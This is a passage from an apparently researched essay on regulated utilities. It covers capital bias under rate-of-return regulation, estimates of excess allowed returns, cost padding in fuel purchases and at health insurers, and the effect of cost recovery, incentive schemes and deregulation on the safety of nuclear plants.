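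The estimate also depends on what the regression controls for. With fewer controls for companies and states, two versions give about 8% less capital for each point of gap, though neither result is significant. A version with more controls gives nearly 10% more capital, and the most detailed versions give 3.4% and 4.4% more. It makes sense to prefer the most detailed versions, since comparing different utilities mixes the effect of the return with the effects of their other differences, but the range of estimates leaves the exact size uncertain.

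Even a comparison of each utility with itself doesn't prove that the allowed return caused the investment. A commission that wants new power lines may grant a higher return to get them. To rule this out, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis looked for an instrument, something that changes the allowed return but has no other connection with investment.

They first tried to estimate the effect using the rounding of allowed returns. If a commission rounds 9.6% down to 9.5% for one company and 9.9% up to 10% for another, the rounding has nothing to do with either company's plans. They also tried using the rules on which year's interest rates a state uses in its rate cases. Both explained 2% or less of the remaining variation in the gap, which is too little to support an estimate, so the causal claim rests on the comparison over time alone.

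A utility can also enlarge its rate base without anyone building anything, for example by taking over assets from a sister company. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis don't separate such transfers from new construction.

### What kind of bias this is

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis present their result as possible new evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect, but they find that capital increases with the allowed return. The basic model predicts the opposite, that a lower allowed return leads to more capital as long as it stays above the cost of capital. Petersen's results match that prediction.

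A simpler explanation fits Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's result better. A utility proposes more projects when each one is more profitable, and its investment is limited by the commission's scrutiny rather than by a cap on returns that always binds. This is still a capital bias, but if they are right, regulators can reduce it by cutting the allowed return, whereas in the basic model that cut makes the utility's choice of inputs worse.

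The evidence that capital replaces labour is also weak. Total operating costs did not change significantly when the gap widened. Per kilowatt-hour, capital rose by 2.6% and operating costs fell by 2.3% for each point the gap widened. This suggests some substitution, but the fall in operating costs is only weakly significant. Capital increased most clearly in local distribution networks, where it rose by 3.1% and operating costs rose by 4.7%. It looks more like utilities were expanding their networks than replacing workers with equipment.

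A bias toward capital may also exist under other forms of regulation. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis cite a 2020 paper by Kuosmanen and Nguyen on this bias among Nordic electricity networks, whose regulators cap the revenue a company may collect.

### What customers pay

In the central estimate, excess returns on utilities' existing capital cost American customers $6.2 billion a year, and the extra capital that these returns encourage adds about $1 billion, for a total of $7.2 billion. The $6.2 billion is a transfer from customers to shareholders that doesn't change what utilities build. The additional $1 billion isn't all waste, because extra equipment is usually of some use. The version published in 2026 also puts the total at about $7 billion.

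Electricity customers pay more than four fifths of the cost, or $5.9 billion a year. That is about 3% of the $204 billion of electricity that investor-owned utilities sold in 2019.

These figures have changed between drafts of the paper. The September 2022 draft gave a range of $2 billion to $20 billion a year, and the April 2024 draft gave $6 billion. The gap and its positive relationship with investment appear in every draft, but a regulator shouldn't treat any one figure as settled.

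### Evidence that utilities build too little

Other researchers have found that regulation held investment back. Between about 1907 and 1920, most American states took over the regulation of electric utilities from cities, which had controlled them through franchise contracts. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* describes two explanations for this change. Utilities may have wanted protection from corrupt city governments, which might cut prices once a plant was built, or they may have expected to capture the state commissions and charge more.

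Both explanations predict higher prices, but only the first predicts more investment. Lyon and Wilson's *Capture or contract?* (2012) found that generating capacity grew more slowly under state regulation from 1902 to 1937. They concluded that capture had outweighed any protection the commissions offered. But they compared two kinds of regulation, so their results don't show what utilities would have built without any. The period they studied also ended before the Supreme Court decided *Hope*.

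Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) reached a similar conclusion about modern distribution networks in *Dynamic natural monopoly regulation*. Using data on American utilities, they fitted a model in which a utility decides how much to invest while knowing that the regulator may later cut its return. They found that utilities invest too little in equipment that would reduce power cuts, because regulators can't credibly promise to keep paying for it. Besanko and Spulber studied this commitment problem in theory.

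Lim and Yurukoglu found that more conservative regulators allow higher returns, which offsets part of the shortfall in investment. But utilities in conservative states lose more of their electricity before it reaches customers, which suggests that their managers have less reason to control costs.

These findings are compatible with Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's. A higher return can lead a utility to expand a distribution network that is still too small. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis acknowledge this possibility and take no position on the best level of investment. So their 2–4% estimate measures how utilities respond to the return, and some of the extra equipment may prevent power cuts that would cost customers more than the equipment does.

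### The dispute over allowed returns

The argument has become more heated as electricity bills have risen. Mark Ellis argues in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) that excessive returns are a root cause of high bills and that legislators should require commissions to set returns equal to the market cost of capital. The average household served by an investor-owned utility paid $137 a month, 15% more than one served by a publicly owned utility, compared with a 3% difference in 2020.

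Ellis also uses share prices to estimate the gap. If a utility earns more on a dollar of equity than investors require, they will pay more than a dollar for it. This method doesn't depend on the capital asset pricing model, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that it also suggests a gap of up to about five percentage points.

Ellis's comparison of bills is weaker evidence. If excess returns are roughly 3% of sales, other costs must explain most of the 15% difference, even allowing for growth in the rate base since 2019. Excess returns are even less likely to explain why the difference widened so quickly, since the central estimate of the gap fell between 2018 and 2022.

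Defenders of the present system point out that returns have been falling. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *New Aii Report Finds Utility ROEs Have Trended Downward Over Two Decades* (2026) warns that blunt caps on the return on equity could undermine long-term investment in the grid. Returns have fallen, but interest rates fell much further for most of that time, so the trend doesn't answer the complaint that allowed returns are too high. The warning about investment deserves more weight. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's own estimates imply that utilities would own 2–4% less capital if commissions cut the return by one percentage point, and Lim and Yurukoglu's work suggests that some of the equipment utilities would forgo is worth having.

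Dunkle Werner and Jarvis propose procedural changes instead of a fixed formula. Commissions could hold rate cases on a set schedule, so that utilities can't delay them while their returns are high. They could also estimate the cost of equity themselves before hearing from the company, so that the company's request is no longer the starting point. Formulas that tie the return to bond yields have a mixed record. California adopted one, and its regulator's staff later concluded that it might have kept returns from adjusting after the 2008 financial crisis.

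## Cost padding at regulated power plants and health insurers

If regulators cut the allowed return to the cost of capital, utilities would no longer profit from overbuilding. But they would still have little reason to avoid cost padding, which means spending more than necessary because customers reimburse the expense.

Some cost padding is slack, where managers don't bother to look for savings. A fuel buyer may renew an expensive contract without getting other quotes. The rest is expense preference, where managers spend money on things they like, such as a larger staff, better offices or wages high enough to avoid a strike. A firm with a capital bias, by contrast, may be working hard to maximise its profit.

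Overspending can be a transfer from customers to suppliers rather than waste. Suppose a utility pays $60 for a ton of coal that it could have bought for $40. If both mines dig coal at the same cost, customers lose $20 and the owner of the expensive mine gains $20. If the expensive mine needs more workers and machines to dig each ton, part of the $20 is waste, because the extra workers and machines could have produced something else.

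### Managers who like to spend

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the best-known account of expense preference in the early 1960s. In his model, shareholders can't watch managers closely, so managers only have to report enough profit to keep shareholders satisfied. Beyond that, managers value a large staff for its own sake, along with perks and any remaining profit they can invest as they like, so they hire more staff than would maximise profit. Williamson pointed to companies that cut their head offices sharply in bad years without producing any less.

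A cap on profit gives managers less reason to resist this preference. Spending $1 million on unnecessary staff reduces an unregulated company's profit by $1 million, but it doesn't reduce the profit of a company that has reached its cap and would otherwise have to return the money to customers. The regulator can still disallow the expense, but only if it can tell that the staff are unnecessary.

### How much of its costs a firm should bear

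Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied what a regulator should do when it can see how much a firm spent but not how hard the firm tried to save. In a simple version of their contract, the regulator lets the firm collect

payment = fixed sum + (1 − b) × actual cost

where b is the share of its costs that the firm bears. If b is 0, customers reimburse everything, as under a pass-through clause. If b is 1, the firm gets a fixed price, as it does under a price cap until the next review.

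Ordinary rate cases fall in between. A utility that finds a permanent saving just after a rate case, when prices will stay fixed for three years, keeps about 18% of the saving's value at a 7% discount rate.

Suppose a company costs $100 million a year to run if its managers make no effort to save. Saving money takes effort, such as long negotiations with suppliers, that never appears in the accounts. Suppose that saving e million dollars takes effort worth e²/40 million dollars. If the company gains b dollars for each dollar it saves, its managers stop when saving one more dollar would take b dollars' worth of effort, which happens at e = 20b.

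With a fixed price, the company saves $20 million through effort worth $10 million, a net gain of $10 million. If it bears half its costs, it has half the incentive to cut them, and it saves $10 million through effort worth $2.5 million. That is a net gain of $7.5 million, three quarters of the gain under a fixed price.

A higher b also exposes the firm to more risk. If a storm adds $10 million to its costs, the firm loses the whole $10 million under a fixed price and $5 million if it bears half. Investors may want a higher return for taking that risk.

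The other drawback is that the company may get a windfall. Suppose the regulator can't tell whether the company's costs without effort are $100 million or $80 million, and considers both equally likely. The regulator has to set the fixed sum high enough for a company with costs of $100 million to break even after its effort. If the company's costs without effort are actually $80 million, it keeps b times the $20 million difference.

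| Share of costs the firm bears | Saving from effort | Windfall if costs are low | Customers pay if costs are high | Customers pay if costs are low | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $80 million | $90 million |
| 25% | $5 million | $5 million | $95.6 million | $80.6 million | $88.1 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $10 million | $92.5 million | $82.5 million | $87.5 million |
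| 75% | $15 million | $15 million | $90.6 million | $85.6 million | $88.1 million |
| 100% | $20 million | $20 million | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |

In this example, customers pay least on average when the firm bears half its costs. A fixed price eliminates the slack, but customers pay as much on average as under full reimbursement, because the possible windfall cancels out their share of the savings.

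Laffont and Tirole are best known for showing that the regulator can do better by offering a choice. Suppose the company can choose either a fixed price of $71 million or full reimbursement. A low-cost company takes the fixed price, cuts its costs to $60 million with $10 million of effort, and keeps the remaining $1 million. A high-cost company chooses reimbursement because it would lose money at the fixed price. Customers then pay $85.5 million on average.

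### Staff and maintenance at power plants

In the late 1990s, many American states stopped regulating the price of power from individual plants. They made utilities sell their plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates. The new owners sold electricity in wholesale markets and kept whatever they saved, which moved b from near 0 to nearly 1. Other states considered the same reform but dropped it after California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, so economists could compare their plants with similar ones in the states that went ahead.

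*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) used data on power plants from 1981 to 1999. In states that eventually restructured their electricity markets, investor-owned plants cut staff by about 3% and non-fuel spending by about 5%, for a given output, after hearings on restructuring began, compared with investor-owned plants in other states. Compared with plants owned by governments and cooperatives, the cuts were about 6% and 12%.

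It isn't obvious which comparison is better. Investor-owned plants elsewhere may also have cut costs in case their own state followed. If so, the smaller figures understate the effect. Publicly owned plants faced little of this pressure, but they also differ from investor-owned plants in size and age. Among plants built before 1960, Fabrizio and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups after 1992.

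Nearly all the savings came from plants that had been using more labour and materials than expected for their output. These plants cut their staff and non-fuel spending by 10–12%, while the leaner plants hardly changed. Slack at the expensive plants explains this better than a recovery from a few bad years, because then the lean plants should have become more expensive as their good years ended, and they didn't. Fabrizio and colleagues found no measurable improvement in fuel efficiency, though their data couldn't rule out a small one.

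Regulated utilities still owned many of these plants when they made the cuts. But most restructuring states had frozen retail prices, so utilities could keep their savings for longer than usual, and they also knew competition was coming.

The plants produced the same electricity with fewer people, which suggests that they had been wasting labour. But non-fuel spending includes maintenance, and a plant can postpone maintenance for years before its output falls. The study didn't measure accidents, so it doesn't show whether any of the 5% saving made the plants less safe.

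### What power plants pay for coal and gas

Fuel is about 80% of the variable cost of generating power from coal, and since the 1970s many commissions have let utilities pass that cost on to customers automatically. If full reimbursement weakens companies' efforts to control costs, the effect should be easy to find in their fuel spending.

*When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2014) compared 87 divested coal plants, which utilities had sold or transferred, with plants within 200 miles that burned the same type of coal and whose regulation hadn't changed. The price the divested plants paid for coal fell by about 12% relative to what their neighbours paid, which saved roughly $1 billion a year. The price divested plants paid for gas didn't change, even though the same utilities had often owned both the coal and the gas plants.

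Cicala attributes the difference to how easily regulators can check fuel prices. Gas is much the same everywhere and has a public market price, so a commission can easily tell if a utility overpays. Coal varies in quality, costs a lot to transport, and is sold mostly through confidential contracts. A utility that pays a high price for it can argue that its boilers need a particular coal.

Some of the $1 billion was a transfer from mines and railways to power companies, but some came from reducing waste. After divestiture, plants bought coal that took about 25% less labour to dig because the seams were thicker and closer to the surface. Plants that had been burning coal from their own state also bought more from elsewhere, which suggests local mines had used their political influence to keep regulated customers.

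Later work casts doubt on the 12% figure. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, found that seven plants belonging to one Illinois utility, Commonwealth Edison, accounted for more than half of the 12% fall. They estimated a fall of 3–5% when they used methods that give less weight to outliers, and they couldn't distinguish that estimate from zero.

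Commonwealth Edison signed long contracts with western mines during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Other utilities renegotiated or bought out similar contracts when coal became cheaper in the 1980s, but in 1990 Commonwealth Edison was still paying $55.62 a ton for coal that Detroit Edison bought from the same mine for $30.16. It renegotiated in 1992, after the state commission began investigating, and later had to refund customers for imprudent purchases. About two thirds of the fall in its coal price came before it sold its plants, so Han and colleagues attribute much of the saving to pressure from the regulator.

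Cicala (2021), in a reply under the same title, accepts that the highest-paying plants strongly influence the average, but found that they reacted to deregulation much like others. Both coal and gas plants cut what they paid for fuel by about as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. Some of this drop could be regression towards the average, since expensive contracts eventually end under any system.

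Regulation probably let a few utilities overpay enormously for coal for years without making the typical utility overpay much. Han and colleagues re-examined only the price of coal, so their criticism doesn't directly affect the finding that divested plants switched to more productive mines.

### Pollution controls and plant size

Evidence from restructuring also suggests that capital bias affects how companies comply with mandates. A 1990 law required coal plants to hold permits for the sulphur they emitted. A plant could buy permits, switch to low-sulphur coal, or install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 per kilowatt for an entire coal plant.

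Cicala reports that only 3 of roughly 200 divested generating units installed a scrubber in the first six years after divestiture. They later began to catch up, but by 2009 they were still about half as likely to have added one as similar units that hadn't been divested. Divested units more often switched to low-sulphur coal.

*Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) found the same tendency in a permit market for smog-causing pollution. Deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned ones to choose pollution controls that required a lot of capital.

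A capital bias would produce these choices, since a regulated utility earns a return on a scrubber but not on coal, but there are other explanations. Owners of local mines that sold high-sulphur coal wanted utilities to install scrubbers so that power plants could keep burning it. An unregulated plant owner is also not assured of recovering its investment, so its investors may require a higher return, which makes a scrubber more expensive for it.

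The extra capital also had some benefit, because a scrubber cuts a plant's sulphur emissions more than switching to cleaner coal does. In a permit market this doesn't reduce total emissions, since another plant can use the permits, but it changes where the pollution occurs. Fowlie found that more of the permitted pollution ended up in states where the air was already worse. A capital bias can therefore lead a regulated firm to choose the more protective way of meeting a safety rule, if that way also needs the most capital.

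*Gold-Plate or Glint* (Yozwiak, 2025) examines the size of 800 fossil-fuel plants from 1990 to 2010, 273 of which utilities sold or transferred. After divestiture, plants were on average 9.1% smaller than they would have been under continued regulation. Yozwiak estimates that the reduction avoided about $25 billion of investment, with a plausible range of $9 billion to $41 billion.

The smaller plants used fuel as efficiently as the regulated ones and produced as much while running, though they ran for fewer hours. Yozwiak calculates that the revenue they lost was probably worth less than the investment they avoided, which suggests that some of the regulated capacity was wasteful. This is stronger evidence than the tests of the 1970s because it compares the same plants before and after regulation ended. But a plant's revenue may not reflect the full value of spare capacity in an emergency.

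Removing power plants from the rate base may also shift the bias to other assets. Yozwiak cites later work by Cicala showing that when states deregulated generation, utilities invested more in their networks, which stayed in the rate base.

### Executives' salaries and drivers' wages

In a 1996 study of American electric utilities, Joskow, Rose and Wolfram found that chief executives earned less in states where investment analysts considered the regulators friendly to consumers. This suggests that regulated managers can't freely spend customers' money on their own pay. An executive's salary is public and easy to challenge at a rate case, so managers may find it safer to take their benefits in less visible forms, such as a larger staff or an easier working life.

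Regulated firms have paid their workers more, at least in trucking. Until around 1980, federal regulators limited entry to the industry and let trucking companies set their rates together. Nancy Rose found in 1987 that under this system unionised drivers earned about 50% more than other drivers, and that the gap fell to less than 30% after deregulation. She estimated that union members had received about two thirds of the industry's gains from regulation.

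Most of that money was a transfer from the trucking companies' customers to drivers, which shows that shareholders may get only a small part of what customers overpay. The money came mainly from restricting competition, though, so it isn't evidence that a cap on returns raises wages.

### Health insurers with a minimum spending ratio

American health insurers face a cap on their margins instead of their return on capital. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required an insurer to spend at least 80% of its premiums on medical claims in the markets for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in the market for large employers. If it spends less, it must refund the difference to policyholders.

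Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims, which leaves $28 for administration and profit. It could comply by lowering premiums to $90, which would leave it $18, or by raising claims to $80, which would leave it $20. If it keeps the same customers either way, it does better by paying more in claims. Unlike a utility commission, its regulator can't refuse to count a claim for being imprudent.

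*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) compares insurers that were below the minimum before the law with insurers that were already above it. In the individual market, the first group's claims rose about 7% relative to the second group's over the first three years. The effect grew from about 5% in 2011 to 11% in 2013, and the insurers furthest below the minimum raised their claims the most. In the group market, the increase was about 2%, which could easily be chance. Premiums didn't clearly change in either market.

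The result for premiums is less certain than the result for claims. Premiums at the affected insurers had been falling relative to other insurers' before 2011, and they kept falling afterwards. Cicala and colleagues treat the later decline as a continuation of the earlier trend, but if that trend would otherwise have stopped, the rule lowered premiums.

It is also unclear how much of the extra spending was waste. Insurers may have bargained less with doctors and hospitals, in which case the extra money was mostly a transfer to those providers. Insurers may also have paid a larger share of patients' bills or covered more treatment, which could be worth more or less than it cost. Marone told the American Economic Association that such a large increase in claims probably lowered some patients' out-of-pocket costs. Relabelling administrative expenses as claims can't explain much of the increase,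 because administrative spending fell far too little.

In a job-market paper, Zhao lists two other studies that link the rule to higher medical costs. The average ratio in the individual market also rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, but the 80% minimum can't explain why the average insurer went so far above it. *Medical Loss Ratio's Role in the Large Group Insurer Market* (2025) reports an average of 90.0% among insurers of large employers for 2014–2020, when their minimum was 85%. The average insurer could have kept a larger margin without breaking the rule, so competition probably limits its profit more than the rule does, and the rule gives it little reason to pad its costs.

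## Safety retrofits and disallowed costs at nuclear plants

When customers reimburse a utility's costs, the utility has little reason to save money, but it also has less reason to resist safety work. American nuclear power is a good place to study this because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, orders the work, while state commissions decide who pays for it when they set a utility's prices. State commissions set prices for most reactor owners until around 2000, when many reactors passed to companies that sell power at market prices.

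### Retrofits after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The NRC then required the owners of every American nuclear plant to install new instruments, review the design of their control rooms, set up emergency centres and improve training. The owners also began paying for joint research into reactor safety.

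New equipment normally entered the rate base, while extra staff and training counted as operating costs. When a reactor was shut down for the work, the utility also needed more expensive power from elsewhere, and it could often charge customers for that power through a fuel clause.

Some safety upgrades were very expensive. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls working at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania just after its owner had spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency diesel generator. In the earlier example, a return gap of one percentage point made a $100 million investment worth about $6.7 million to shareholders, so a utility with that gap would have welcomed an order to build one.

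But many of the retrofits came when allowed returns may have been too low. By Rothwell and Eastman's market-based measure, the allowed return was 1.8 percentage points below the cost of capital in 1981. If a shortfall of that size had lasted for 20 years, a $100 million retrofit would have cost shareholders about $12 million, and any wait for the next rate case would have added to the loss. The Kemeny Commission had already warned in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) that utilities might hold back on new safety measures if state commissions were slow to add the costs to the rate base or refused to. It asked state commissions to consider safety explicitly when they ruled on such costs.

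The NRC's staff concluded that the problem was real but small. The NRC's *Task IV.F* records their reasoning that a utility had to follow the NRC's technical rules to keep its licence, and that taking risks would save it little compared with what it would lose in an accident. They still increased inspections of new plants during start-up tests, when an owner eager to begin commercial operation might take shortcuts.

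State commissions generally let utilities recover safety costs. In 1984 the NRC stopped checking whether each regulated utility could afford to operate its reactor safely. To justify this rule, its staff visited seven state commissions, telephoned two more and analysed a national survey. Every commission they visited said that utilities could recover safety-related operating costs if they had spent the money prudently. The only refusal in the survey was in Arkansas, and that case was under appeal. Most commissions set overall prices high enough to cover nuclear safety along with everything else, rather than setting money aside for it.

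This evidence relies heavily on the commissions' descriptions of their own practice. Opponents of the rule also pointed out that a utility might collect the money and not spend it on safety. The NRC accepted this but said its inspectors were responsible for preventing it. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Coalition for the Environment v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), where Judge Robert Bork wrote that the NRC had only ever required "reasonable assurance" that the funds would be there, not certainty. The opponents' concern was still valid, since a utility that skips work already included in its prices keeps the money.

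Even so, cost recovery removed most of a utility's financial reason to fight an NRC order. It probably did less to encourage safety work that the NRC hadn't ordered. An order was strong evidence that a cost was prudent, but a utility commission might later question the cost of a voluntary upgrade. A cautious utility therefore had a reason to wait until the NRC told it to act. The Kemeny Commission thought that a plant could meet every federal requirement and still be unsafe.

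Regulators can also require too much equipment. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argued that each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new hazards. A utility that earns a return on the device has little reason to raise this objection. However, Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that reactors that went through longer federal licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events. This suggests that close scrutiny had some benefit, but it doesn't show which retrofits were worthwhile.

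### The disallowances of the 1980s

Utilities had a much harder time recovering the cost of building new reactors. The NRC recognised this difference and kept its financial checks for companies seeking permission to build, because utilities had recently cancelled or postponed so many half-finished plants.

State commissions applied the prudence test to the finished plants, judging whether the utility's decisions were reasonable given what it knew at the time. Burns (1985) traces the test to the Massachusetts commission, which used it as early as 1914, and to a 1923 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. The test was hard to apply to a reactor that had taken 15 years to build. Workers might have replaced a set of pipe supports because the NRC changed its rules after Three Mile Island, in which case customers should pay, or because a contractor misread the drawings, in which case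 shareholders should. Often both had happened at the same plant.

State commissions disallowed about $19 billion of investment in power plants between 1981 and 1991, much of it nuclear, according to the economists Thomas Lyon and John Mayo. One of the largest cases was Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island that the local utility had expected to build for less than $100 million but that eventually cost more than $5 billion. In 1985 New York's commission ruled that the utility had spent about $1.4 billion of this imprudently. Shoreham never operated commercially, because after Three Mile Island the NRC required an evacuation plan and the local government refused to take part in one.

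Commissions could also refuse to let utilities charge customers for prudent decisions that had turned out badly. Under the "used and useful" test, customers don't have to pay for a plant they don't need, even if the utility had good reason to expect them to need it. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court let Pennsylvania stop utilities from charging customers for plants that the utilities had sensibly begun and later cancelled. Supporters say a competitive company would bear the same loss, but it would also keep the profit when an investment did unusually well, while a regulated utility earns at most its allowed return.

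This asymmetry can outweigh a positive return gap. The $100 million investment is worth $6.7 million to shareholders if the commission accepts all of it. If the commission disallows $30 million, shareholders lose that sum and the surplus they would have earned on it, which leaves them about $25 million worse off than if they had never invested. The utility breaks even on average if the chance of such a disallowance is about one in five.

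### Whether disallowances cause too much capital or too little

*Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* (Douglas, Garrett and Rhine, 2009) shows that a disallowance, which ought to discourage overbuilding, can in theory sometimes encourage it. A disallowance lowers the utility's overall return on investment, and in the Averch–Johnson model a lower return worsens the distortion, as long as it stays above the cost of capital.

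The firm from the earlier example shows how this could work. It has an allowed return of 10% and a cost of capital of 8%. Suppose it expects the commission to disallow a tenth of its capital, whatever it builds. It can then collect

wL + 0.10 × 0.9K = wL + 0.09K

so it behaves as if the allowed return were 9%. Its capital per worker rises from 2.4 to 2.7 times the cheapest level, and its costs rise from 9.7% to 12.3% above the minimum. If it expects to lose a fifth of its capital, its effective return is 8% and it no longer gains anything by investing. If it expects to lose more than that, it would rather not build at all.

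There are two reasons to doubt that this happens much in practice. In the argument, a disallowance works like a tax on all capital, but a commission that does its job well disallows only the wasteful part. A utility that expects to lose money on unnecessary equipment has reason not to buy it. The argument also depends on utilities adding capital when their returns fall, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that their capital grows when returns rise.

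The more common worry is that disallowances discourage utilities from investing. Besanko and Spulber's theory predicts this when a regulator can't commit to its promises, and Lim and Yurukoglu's estimates for distribution networks support that prediction. Lyon and Mayo found that utilities tended to invest less after their own costs were disallowed, but that other utilities in the same state mostly did not. This pattern looks more like the effect of a penalty on particular companies than a general loss of confidence in regulators.

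Disallowances may also make utilities less candid. After a breakdown, a well-run plant investigates the cause and writes down its own mistakes, and a state commission can use that document as evidence of imprudence. In 1990, some commenters on the NRC's policy on bonus schemes asked commissions not to use such investigations when deciding which costs to disallow. If managers expect each admission to cost shareholders money, they have a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

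### Bonuses for running the reactor

Under ordinary regulation, an idle reactor costs its owner little. The utility buys coal or gas to replace the lost power, and customers pay for the fuel unless the commission finds that the utility caused the outage through imprudence. By 1990 many commissions had tried to fix this by tying part of a utility's revenue to how well its reactors ran. The NRC's *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (1991) counted 21 such programmes, covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven used a fixed formula to set a reward or penalty. In most of the others, the state commission judged performance case by case.

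A typical measure was the capacity factor, a reactor's actual output as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. A formula based on it can avoid disputes about prudence, but it can also make a safety shutdown very expensive.

Suppose a utility pays a $10 million penalty if its reactor's capacity factor for the year is below 70%. In late December the reactor is on course for 70.3% when an engineer asks for a two-day shutdown to inspect a pump. The shutdown would lower the capacity factor to about 69.75% and trigger the full penalty. If the penalty were instead $1 million for each percentage point below 70%, the same shutdown would cost the utility about $250,000. If the rule set no penalty between 65% and 75%, there would be no penalty for the shutdown.

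The NRC warned state commissions about schemes of the first kind. In the policy statement its staff submitted for final approval in May 1991, it objected to sharp thresholds and short measuring periods because they might lead a utility to delay a shutdown or hurry repairs. It recommended a wide band with no reward or penalty, and averaging results over three or four years. In the example, a two-day shutdown changes a one-year figure by 0.55 percentage points but a four-year average by 0.14.

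The NRC also asked state commissions not to base payments on its inspection ratings. Massachusetts had partly based payments for the Pilgrim plant on them. Inspectors used the ratings to decide which areas needed a closer look, and with money at stake, a utility might work on raising its score and neglect the underlying fault. A Massachusetts consumer group that had helped negotiate the Pilgrim scheme replied that it had looked for measures that would reward timely maintenance and give early warning of trouble. The NRC had argued that incentive schemes should give safety as much weight as production, which is hard to do without a way to measure safety.

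Nobody had shown that the schemes did any harm. The NRC thought they had little influence on safety, and most utilities in its 1991 survey said that the targets hadn't appreciably changed how they managed their reactors. Many schemes were too new to judge. According to the *Draft Policy Statement on the Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1990), the NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, didn't think the statement was necessary at that time, but he approved the draft for public comment and put off a final judgment until the comments were in. The final version left the states free to design their own schemes and asked utilities to report them.

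California went further than a bonus and tied a plant's revenue to its output. In 1988 its utility commission approved a settlement for Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant owned by Pacific Gas and Electric. The commission's consumer advocates had wanted to disallow about $4.4 billion of the plant's cost of roughly $5.5 billion. The settlement replaced the usual cost recovery with a set price for each kilowatt-hour, and for 28 years the company would bear the cost of breakdowns, long outages and new regulations. This gave the company a strong reason to keep the plant reliable. It also gave the company more reason to oppose new NRC rules than a utility with ordinary cost recovery would have, because its shareholders would bear the cost of complying.

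### Reactors that sold power at market prices

When states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had no right to recover their costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) used 40 years of reactor-level records to compare reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. After a sale, a reactor produced about 10 percentage points more of its maximum output than it otherwise would have, mainly because outages were shorter. In the 2011 working paper, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it prevented almost 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

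The sales also put many reactors under a few experienced operators, so the change in incentives may not be the only cause of the gain. But Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of it. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) reproduced the increase in output with more years of data. The American experience may not apply everywhere, since *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) found that the effects of restructuring on reactor reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada.

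The extra output could have made the plants less safe, because a company can shorten an outage by leaving repairs undone as well as by planning it better. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore made the same kind of comparison for several safety measures, controlling for national trends and differences in the reactors' size and technology. The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of them fell at the reactors that utilities had sold, relative to those they had kept. The estimates are imprecise because such events are uncommon.

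The extra output makes the result a little more impressive. A reactor that goes from running 80% of the time to 90% has 12.5% more hours in which something can go wrong, so events per operating hour would have to fall by 11% for the annual total to stay the same.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for initiating events. After they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, the effect was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a short comment (2019). The conclusion that the sales didn't worsen these measures is safer than the conclusion that the sales improved them.

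Even the weaker conclusion matters, because the NRC had excused utilities from financial checks on the grounds that cost-based prices would pay for safe operation. The NRC (1997) repeated this rationale as deregulation approached. If reactors needed guaranteed cost recovery to be safe, those that lost it should have become less safe, but by the available measures they didn't.

The most likely reason is that outages became expensive for the owner. At about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price implied by Davis and Wolfram's figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses around $1.4 million of revenue each day it is idle, and the owner saves very little because nuclear fuel is cheap. A malfunction can shut a reactor for weeks, and the NRC can keep it shut for much longer if it finds the plant unsafe. An owner paid the market price bears that loss and so has a strong reason to maintain the plant well,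 whereas a regulated utility could pass much of the cost of replacement power on to customers.

This explanation depends on the NRC's oversight, and Hausman doubts that the result would hold if safety regulation became less strict. Federal inspection continued after the sales, and the NRC also examined the new owners' finances because these owners couldn't ask a state commission for more money (*Federal Register*, 2004). So the comparison can't show how market prices would affect safety without a strong regulator. An owner has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits its liability for one.

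The measures also have limits. Initiating events cost an owner revenue, so they should become less common when outages become more expensive. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during maintenance, so their exposure could fall just because outages were shorter. Neither measure would necessarily reveal neglect of an emergency system that a plant rarely uses.

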